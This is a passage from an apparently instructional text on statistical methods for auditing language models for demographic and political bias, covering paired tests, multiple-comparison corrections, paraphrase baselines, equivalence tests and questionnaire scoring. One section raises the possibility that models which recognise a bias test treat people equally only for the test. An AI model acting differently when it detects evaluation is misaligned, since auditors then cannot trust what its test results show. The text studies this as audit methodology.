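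McNemar's test ignores the 940 pairs with the same decision in both versions, because they don't favour either name. If gender has no systematic effect, each of the other 60 pairs is like the toss of a fair coin, and about 30 should favour the man. With $b$ pairs that favour A and $c$ that favour B, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(38-22)^2}{38+22} = 4.27.$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if only chance were involved, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for 60 coin tosses gives 0.052, so the evidence is borderline. The invented refund cases at the start, where 18 pairs favoured the man and 2 the woman, give a statistic of 12.8 and a p-value of about 0.0003. That is far stronger evidence, even though there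 were only a tenth as many pairs.

The same logic applies to the résumés. Of the 1,323 employers, 111 gave more callbacks to the white applicants, 46 gave more to the Black applicants, and 1,166 treated both groups equally. McNemar's statistic is 26.9, a value that would almost never occur by chance.

Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. The standard error of the 1.6-point gap is 0.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.1. If the 1,000 men and 1,000 women had come from unrelated applications, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, too large to distinguish the gap from chance.

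The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but repeated runs of one case are not. Young and Matthews therefore averaged the differences within each case before testing them. If a patient's identity has no effect, the average difference for each case is as likely to be positive as negative, so they compared the observed result with the results for other combinations of plus and minus signs. Six cases have only $2^6 = 64$ combinations. Even if all six differences have the same sign, the p-value can't be lower than 2/64, or 0.031, however many times they run the prompts.

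### Correcting for many tests

A bias audit usually involves more than one test. If the researcher runs independent tests of the loan model for 12 attributes at the 5% significance level, and none of the attributes has an effect, the chance that at least one test still comes out significant is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 tests the threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, so the loan result, with a p-value of 0.04, fails. The correction keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real effects harder to detect. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that fails.

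The Benjamini-Hochberg method has a different aim. It accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the effects reported, usually to 5%. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than

$$\frac{k}{m} \times 0.05,$$

where $k$ is its position in the list, and reports that effect and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest of the 12 p-values are as follows, and the other eight are above 0.05.

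| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |

One effect remains significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction, and three remain significant after Benjamini-Hochberg. The latter suits a broad search whose findings someone will recheck, while Bonferroni or Holm suits a study in which even one false finding of bias would do serious harm.

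The conclusion can also depend on which tests the researcher groups together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between a patient and the reference, a White man with the same symptoms. When they applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all of them, none was significant. When they applied Holm's method separately to the seven comparisons for each configuration, set of cases, cue and outcome, six in total were significant. A hospital about to use one model has good reason to look at that model's results on their own, but someone who wants to say whether language models in general show this bias should count all the tests.

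### The pain-management audit

In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities get less pain treatment than White patients. Young and Matthews tested whether language models repeat this pattern and found no sign that they do. In all six significant differences, a Black patient got a higher pain rating or was offered an opioid more often than the White man. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

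The result is less certain for opioids. With only six cases, the first part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. The 50 Q-Pain cases narrowed the range, but the expert's answer in all of them is to offer an opioid, so they can't show whether a model treats patients equally when it should refuse. Also, 9 of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer opioids more often to any other patient. Young and Matthews present the work as exploratory. They didn't register their hypotheses in advance, and they wrote the final versions after seeing the first results.

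Their audit gives a good reason to use several names per group. One model, Gemma 3 12B, gave slightly higher pain ratings to every other group than to White men, but this difference came almost entirely from one of the two names used for White men. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than those of "Greg Baker" and only 0.01 points higher than those of "Todd Walsh". The researchers didn't formally test the difference between the two names, but if they had used only "Greg Baker", the pattern could have looked like a finding about race.

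Answers differed much more between models than between patients. The White man got the high opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's answers and 93% of another's. The hospital's choice of model could matter far more to a patient than any bias this audit could detect.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they repeated an identical prompt with a new random draw. Also changing the patient's identity raised this rate by a median of only half a percentage point. Without this comparison, readers could have mistaken many of the changed answers for effects of race or sex.

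### The case for a stricter comparison

Repeating the prompt shows how much answers vary when the text stays the same. But a gender swap changes the text, and even harmless changes to a prompt can change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that most studies of counterfactual pairs have ignored this effect.

The researchers took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, leaving out those where gender is clinically relevant, and swapped all the words that indicate the patient's gender. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When the researchers left the gender as it was and paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer to 14.1%, and the 0.8-point difference was well within chance. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. This 1.4-point difference was statistically significant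 (p = 0.038), but much smaller than the 7.4% rate alone suggests.

The argument comes from causal inference. A researcher who asks what effect gender has on an answer assumes that gender has a single effect. But she could change the gender by replacing "he" with "she", "Mr" with "Ms", or "a 45-year-old man" with "a 45-year-old woman". If these edits have different effects, her question has no single answer. Statisticians use the term "treatment variation irrelevance" for the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect.

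Every such edit is also a compound treatment, which changes several things at once. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes which tokens the model reads and how common the resulting phrases are. An older example of this problem is that a name changed to test employers for bias might also suggest a different social class.

Counterfactual pairs can still be useful. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to deal with compound treatments, one of which is to vary how the change appears in the text and check that the effect stays the same. Tamkin and colleagues did something close to this when they rewrote their cases in six styles and used both labels and names. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much a harmless edit of the same size changes the answers.

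### Building a matched paraphrase baseline

The harmless edit has to be about as large as the swap, because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. If the researcher compares a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite, she could therefore miss a real bias. To avoid this, the researchers built a matched paraphrase for each case:

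1. Count the token edits that the gender swap requires, and divide by the length of the original prompt.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the original without changing its meaning or the patient's gender, and to change the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result, tell the model how far off it was, and let it try again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
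4. If no attempt comes close enough, use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

In one case, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The swap changes one of the 58 tokens, and the matched paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

Matching works well for small edits but badly for large ones. Of the 200 paraphrases the researchers made to match changes to a patient's gender, 98% were within the tolerance. When the change under study altered more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases were within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little.

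The researcher then gives the model all three versions of each case. She measures how much the answer changes from original to swap and from original to paraphrase, and tests whether the first change is larger on average.

Yang and colleagues checked that this method can detect an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for the 70B model, far above the baseline. As expected, making patients one year older and asking the same question had almost no effect beyond the baseline.

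### Measuring the size and direction of the change

The flip rate is the simplest measure of change, but it misses shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer the same. For example, if swapping the gender lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the flip rate doesn't count this as a change.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves. If $P$ is the distribution of answers before the edit, $Q$ the distribution after it and $M$ their average, the divergence is

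$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the change from 0.95 to 0.85, it is 0.02. A statistical test can detect a difference this small if it recurs across many cases.

Yang and colleagues compared the measures in a simulation by adding random shifts to a model's real log-odds. Jensen-Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate shifts, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than the 5% false-alarm rate.

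Neither measure shows direction, however. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 have the same divergence. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference in log-odds between the swapped version of case $i$ and its baseline, $d_i$ is +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever else affects the answer. Suppose that turning a man into a woman lowers the log-odds by 0.6 in one case, and turning a woman into a man raises them by 0.4 in another. The estimate of $\beta$ is then −0.5, because both changes put the woman at a disadvantage. If swaps shift the answers at random, the positive and negative changes cancel and the estimate is close to zero.

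For bias, the direction in which answers flip usually matters more than how often they flip, and the flip rate can be a very poor guide to direction. Young and Matthews (2026) show this in *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency-room decisions. They had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 cases based on real patients, each in a male and a female version. They then removed the name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions identical, so that any remaining flips were noise.

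| Model | Details in the prompt | Flip rate | Ratio of flips against the woman to flips against the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Name, age and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None of these | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Name, age and gender | 43.8% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | None of these | 63.5% | 0.99 |

When the prompt included the patient's details, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. The flip rate did not reveal this bias, because the model's ratings changed just as often without gender in the prompt. Nemotron-3-Super's ratings were erratic, with by far the highest flip rate of the five models but almost no bias in either direction.

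When the audit's researchers removed the name and gender but kept the age, the ratio for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 1.25. This is hard to explain, because the two versions should again have been identical. Some gendered words may have remained in the text, or the ratio may be noisier than it appears.

### Which effects survive the baseline

Yang and colleagues applied the matched paraphrase baseline to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions about their care. An earlier study had concluded from these data that models are more sensitive than doctors to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues tested four changes to the text: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They ran 120 tests, covering each combination of the four changes, three questions, two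 Llama 3.1 models and five measures.

After a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12, only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model. These five results need some caution, because colourful language changed so many tokens that some of the paraphrases couldn't change as many. Neither change to the patient's gender had a significant effect on any question in either model.

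The researchers also compared the same changes with repeated runs of the original prompt. Of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 exceeded this sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not pass the test against the paraphrase baseline. This suggests that using repeated runs as the only baseline would make many harmless effects look like sensitivity to the patient. The exact figure of 12 in 14 is less informative, because the two tests used different measures and the paraphrase test is more demanding in other ways.

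On DiscrimEval, none of the 14 contrasts in gender, race and age was significantly larger than the paraphrase baseline in either Llama model, although both models at first seemed to behave much like Claude 2.0. For the 70B model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict the original one, which concerned another model.

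This result is also weaker evidence against bias than it may seem, because the tests on DiscrimEval ignored the direction of the changes. Suppose naming a race raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half of the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. A test that compares only the sizes of these changes may find no difference, even though the paraphrase has no effect on average and the change of race always helps the same group. An average shift of 1.00 could be a systematic bias of this kind. Checking this would require comparing the average signed shift with that of the paraphrases.

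A signed test did find a clear bias in another experiment. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing the person in a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, and the probability of such a result by chance was far below one in a billion. The flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate was no longer significant, but the signed effect was as clear as before.

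How much this bias matters in practice depends on the case. When the model is undecided, a shift of −0.5 lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Most of the biographies made the profession so obvious that the shift couldn't change the answer. The bias would matter more where many cases are borderline, as may well be true in hiring and lending.

### Limits of the baseline

Paraphrases by a language model don't always preserve the meaning. In a medical case, a slightly different word can make a symptom sound more serious, and the model being tested may be right to change its answer. The baseline then includes some justified changes and is too high. This makes the test conservative, because a real effect of gender has to be larger to stand out.

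The samples were also small, with 100 patients in MedPerturb and 70 scenarios in DiscrimEval, so a moderate bias could easily go undetected, especially after a strict correction for multiple tests. If a result isn't significant, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of the swap from that of a paraphrase, but the model may still treat people unequally. Showing that a difference is too small to matter requires an equivalence test, which the next section explains.

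The most sensitive measures need the model's token probabilities, which companies don't provide for some commercial models, including Claude. These measures also don't suit long, open-ended answers, because the probability of the next token is weak evidence about the content of the whole reply. Without token probabilities, a researcher can still pair the model's answers with its answers to matched paraphrases and look at the direction of the changes, but she will need many more cases or repeated runs to detect a bias of the same size.

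## Comparing cues and question formats in bias tests

Audits of language models often disagree about racial and gender bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and in the other two the direction of bias depended on the group. In one of these, two models preferred candidates with women's names when choosing among several applicants, but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when assessing one applicant at a time.

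The audits used different cues and question formats. To find out how much these choices matter, researchers have to vary them while keeping the models and cases the same.

### Four ways to signal a group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four cues in 14,440 requests for advice. The user asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to ask for, or whether someone's conduct is illegal. The right answer never depends on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled the user's group in these ways:

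- Name: a note before the request gives the user's name, such as Tyrone.
- Explicit label: the note describes the user as, for example, a Black male.
- Dialogue history: an earlier chat between a member of the group and a language model precedes the request.
- Dialect: a language model translates the request into African American English, and a native speaker checks the translation.

They ran the resulting 14.8 million prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

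If two cues for the same group are interchangeable, they should change the answers to the same requests in the same way. To check this, Tonneau and colleagues also sent each request without a cue. They subtracted the average answer without the cue from the average answer with it, which gives one shift per request. Here are invented shifts in the probability of "yes":

| Cue | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
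|---|---|---|---|
| Name | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Label | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Dialect | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

The Pearson correlation between the shifts $d_i$ from one cue and $e_i$ from another is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)(e_i - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2 \, \sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}}.$$

It is 1 for the name and the label because the label has twice the name's effect on every request. It is 0.5 for the name and the dialect because their effects share only part of the pattern. The real averages were as follows.

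| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, chats from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialect and any other cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, different types of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group it signalled did. The correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out bias, however, because the correlation could be 1 even if the Black version of a cue lowered the probability of "yes" by an extra 0.05 on every request.

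Some of dialect's low correlation may be noise, because each request has only one dialect version, which was run at most three times per model. The shift for names averages over 100 names per race from each list. The near-perfect agreement between name lists may be slightly too high, because both lists' shifts are measured against the same answers without a cue, and any chance errors in those answers affect both.

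### When the cue changes the verdict

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, this ratio ranged from 0.96 with one cue to 1.02 with another. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one cue produced a gap in favour of Black users and another produced a gap against them, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count was the same for men and women.

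The verdict from a single cue differed from the majority verdict across cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction of the gap wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That is somewhat too strong, because "no difference" was also a possible verdict, so some disagreements are between a small gap and none. The majority verdict also gives extra weight to names, because the three name lists counted as separate cues. Most gaps were only a few percent, and with so many prompts even tiny gaps become statistically significant.

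One reason for the disagreement is that some cues hardly signal race to the model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, 9% to 36% of the time from a name (depending on the list of names), 10% of the time from dialect, and less than 1% of the time from an earlier chat. An audit that finds no bias with names may therefore have used names that the model didn't associate with any race.

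A cue can also change answers without signalling race. OLMo 2 never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect shifted its average outcomes by 4% to 8%, more than in any other model. Part of this effect may be ordinary prompt sensitivity, because dialect changes the wording of the request, but people who write in that dialect are treated differently whatever the cause. A matched paraphrase baseline could help separate prompt sensitivity from the rest of the effect.

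Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, across seven models. They correlated the answers themselves instead of the shifts from a baseline. Most questions get much the same answer whoever asks, so the answers correlate strongly even if the cues shift them in different ways.

Whether Weeber and colleagues found differences between groups depended heavily on the cue. For each cue, they made 24 comparisons, covering age, gender and race on eight tasks. A name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) led to a significant difference in 1 comparison, chats written by real people in 9, and an explicit statement by the user in 20. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take such a statement as a request to tailor its answer. In *The Prompt Makes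 the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) similarly report that when models play members of a group, names lead to less stereotyped self-descriptions than explicit labels do.

The best cue for an audit is therefore the one that will appear in the model's inputs in real use. A company that screens résumés should test names, while a chatbot developer has more reason to test dialect and earlier chats.

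### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk kept the cue the same and varied the question. He wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, used names to signal race and gender, and gave the appeals to 14 models.

When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants and Asian claimants 0.05 points more. When they ranked several appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White claimants and Black claimants about level with White claimants. The gap for Asian claimants changed direction between the two formats but was small in both.

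In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Lukk also disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names among the stories. The average gap between White claimants and other groups then rose from $36 to $121.

He concludes that tests with identical appeals understate bias, but the comparison lacks a control. The two figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance alone would make them positive. Chance has a larger effect when the stories differ, because in a limited sample a group can get more money just by having the more moving stories. Part of the increase may therefore be due to chance rather than race.

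### A test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took twelve job applications, twelve credit files and twelve emergency cases from *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), and paired each with 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered a total of 40,726 requests to rate one application from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision about it, or rank four applications with ties allowed.

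The researchers planned 36 contrasts in advance, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian job applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction for multiple tests. Their main test, of whether the gap between Black and White applicants changes between rating and ranking, was not significant either. Its confidence interval was too wide to exclude a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this test alone provides little evidence either way.

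A null result can mean that there is no bias or that the test couldn't detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran took several steps to tell these possibilities apart.

### Disguised tests and placebos

The ranking task used four kinds of bundle, each with four candidates. The candidates' applications were either identical or different in quality, and their names came either from four racial groups or all from the same group.

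Disguised bundles combine different applications with names from different groups, and no single bundle looks like a test of race. Over the whole set, each group appears equally often at each quality level and in each list position, so averaging over the bundles cancels the effects of quality and position. Placebo bundles have the same structure, but all the names come from one group and the researchers assign them to made-up groups. Any gap between the made-up groups must be due to chance, which provides the control that Lukk's comparison lacks.

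Vohra and Ravikiran also showed each model, in a new session, some of the requests it had already received and asked what their purpose was. Some questions were open-ended, and others listed five possible purposes, including a test of fairness or demographic bias.

| Applications | Difference between candidates | Ranked as ties | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, multiple choice |
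|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Racial group of the name | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical | Hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different | Racial group of the name (disguised) | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different | Made-up groups (placebo) | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models nearly always recognised the transparent test, in which only the racial group associated with the name differs. The open-ended question is a better measure of recognition than the multiple-choice one. When given the multiple-choice question, models called 74% of the placebo bundles fairness tests, evidently because the list of options suggested the answer.

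A model that recognizes a bias test may treat everyone equally only for the test, which limits what a transparent test can measure. But the models also ranked candidates as equal when only a hobby differed, so they may have been following the instruction, which allowed ties between equally good applications. The experiment can't separate these explanations because identical applications and recognition always occurred together. Either way, a ranking in which everyone ties doesn't reveal the model's preferences, so only the disguised bundles can show whether race affects the order.

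This also weakens one argument for suspicion in Lukk's results. He notes that models split money equally when only the claimants' race or gender differed, but hardly ever when the cause of their need differed. But the cause of a need can be a legitimate reason to give someone more. A hobby is a better comparison because, like a name, it is irrelevant to the decision.

The problem mainly affects side-by-side comparisons. Asked the open question about single applications, the models never called them fairness tests.

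### Planted disparities and equivalence tests

Another way to check a null result is to add a known bias to the data and see whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of four sizes to the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
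| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted effects, but the two smallest can't be distinguished from zero. So the analysis would have found a large bias in triage but could easily have missed one as small as Lukk's.

Equivalence tests address small effects directly. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no gap and asks whether the data contradict it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some margin $\Delta$, in one direction or the other. If the data contradict both possibilities, the researcher can conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin. With an estimated gap $\hat d$ and standard error SE, this requires

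$$-\Delta < \hat d - 1.645\,\text{SE} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \Delta.$$

In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses the 5% level.

The researcher must fix the margin before running the test, or she could choose one that fits the result. Vohra and Ravikiran used the effects that Lukk had published, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The results for Black and White job applicants were:

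| Format | Estimated gap | 90% interval | Margin | Smaller than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | 0.009 to 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, first 150 bundles | +0.022 positions | −0.07 to 0.12 | 0.067 | Not shown |
| Ranking, all 750 bundles | +0.008 positions | −0.036 to 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |

The researchers added 600 bundles after seeing that the first 150 were too few, and they report this extension separately from the planned contrasts.

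Black applicants probably had a slight advantage in the hiring ratings, since the gap is smaller than Lukk's but its interval doesn't include zero. Ratings of credit files showed a similar advantage of 0.045 points. Neither advantage was significant after correction for 36 tests, but that doesn't mean there was no effect, and the similarity of the two estimates is some evidence of a real one. In an exploratory rerun of the hiring ratings on two models with reasoning switched on, the advantage shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

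The ranking tests in lending and triage are inconclusive. They could miss a penalty as large as the one Lukk found, because the smallest gaps they would detect 80% of the time are 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, both well above the margin of 0.067.

The results also don't refute Lukk's finding about charity appeals. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave his appeals to their five models, both effects had the same direction as in his study, but the confidence intervals included zero. The reversal may depend on something in those appeals. It may also depend on having to rank the claimants without ties, which Vohra and Ravikiran allowed.

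### Effects of the audit itself

Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so position mattered at least about as much as race or gender, but not demonstrably more. Balancing the order keeps this effect out of the audit's results, but an employer who always lists applicants in order of arrival would still give the first one an advantage.

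The audit also nearly produced a false finding of bias. To check whether wording mattered, Vohra and Ravikiran repeated some of the hiring ratings with two reworded instructions. With one of them, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, a gap several times larger than any other racial gap in the ratings.

The cause was an error in how the researchers combined names and applications. In the main experiment, every application appeared with every name. In the smaller one, each application appeared with only some of the names, and the weaker applications happened to get more of the Black names. Even under the original instruction, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with White names averaged 3.39.

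When the researchers compared the two groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that each application had the same number from every group, and the effect was +0.01. A simple way to catch this error is to check that the applications given to each group have the same average score in the main experiment.

### Other audits of the same decisions

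Morla and colleagues used their own benchmark to test Llama 3.1 8B and three Anthropic models. Each application appeared in six versions, each with a name that signalled a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias.

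They later realised that the comparison was unfair, because the range of six numbers is normally larger than the difference between two. This is the same problem as with the spread over prompt variants, which grows with their number. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected range is $1.128\sigma$ for two draws and $2.534\sigma$ for six, so the ratio is

$$\frac{2.534}{1.128} = 2.25$$

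even without any bias. Nearly all of the apparent disparity came from this mistake.

The corrected analysis shuffles the group labels among the six scores of each application 10,000 times. If the group doesn't matter, the real group averages should be no further apart than the shuffled ones usually are. Of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt style, four showed significant differences after correction, all in hiring. In all four, the names of White men had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group.

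The test shows only that the groups differ, and picking out the lowest group afterwards could be misleading. But with all prompt styles combined, White men's names also came last in both the original twelve job applications and the twelve that the researchers added later. The chance of one particular group coming last both times is 1 in 36.

This fits the slight advantage for Black job applicants in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, which is about 1% of the scale's length, but the two studies aren't fully independent because they share applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with paired résumés and found that the direction of the racial gap had reversed between model generations, with newer models favouring Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring decisions showed no such advantage, with an estimate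 of −0.2 points and an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

Another résumé study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found a more consistent gap, between men and women. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. Each model was tested in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

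Besides different names, the male versions of these résumés had stereotypically male descriptions, such as "decisive" or "technical lead", while the female versions had words like "empathetic" or "people manager". In a separate experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers paired each set of descriptions with both male and female names, titles and pronouns. The male descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronoun raised it in only four. Much of the gap therefore came from wording that an employer might consider relevant to the job.

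Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gender gap in any format. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 salary questions, its figures for women ranged from 0.1% below to 0.7% above those for men, depending on the cue. Newer models may treat men and women more equally, or the gap may be smaller because neither study used gendered descriptions. Testing current models on Keita and colleagues' résumés would help distinguish these explanations.

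## Questionnaires and paired requests on political topics

Counterfactual pairs test whether a model treats similar people differently. Researchers who study political bias examine whether a model's answers favour one political side, often using questionnaires written for people.

### How answers become a position

The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. To test a model, a researcher sends it each proposition with an instruction to pick an option, then scores the answers as if a person had given them.

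The website keeps its scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. Each coordinate is a constant plus a sum of points:

$$C = c_0 + \sum_q w_q(a_q)$$

Here $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points for giving answer $a_q$ to proposition $q$. The economic coordinate depends on 18 propositions and the social one on 43, while one proposition affects neither. To compensate, each economic proposition counts for more on average. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points, compared with 0.47 for the social coordinate.

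Because so few propositions carry heavy weight, the result of a single pass is noisy. If a model answers at random, its economic coordinate has a variance of 3.91, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The coordinate would be more than 2 points left or right of the centre in nearly a third of passes, and a researcher who ran the test once could mistake this for a political lean.

When researchers average answers over many passes, random answers produce a score near the centre. A model that always picks the first option also scores near the centre if the researchers rotate the order of the options. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn that a small model with a central score may not be moderate, because its answers may have little to do with the propositions.

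### Forced choices, wording and language

Röttger and colleagues influentially criticised such tests in 2024, likening the Political Compass to a spinning arrow. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of the main findings, that measured bias depends heavily on whether the model has to choose an option or can answer in its own words.

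Forcing a model to choose can produce a strong preference. The research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This objection has some support from an audit of real users' accounts, Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), which found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The forced choices may still matter, since a preference that strong could also affect which facts a longer answer emphasises.

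Wording can also reverse an answer. Haller and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether innocent people have no need to fear state security measures, and the model's most likely answer changed from no to yes when they paraphrased the statement.

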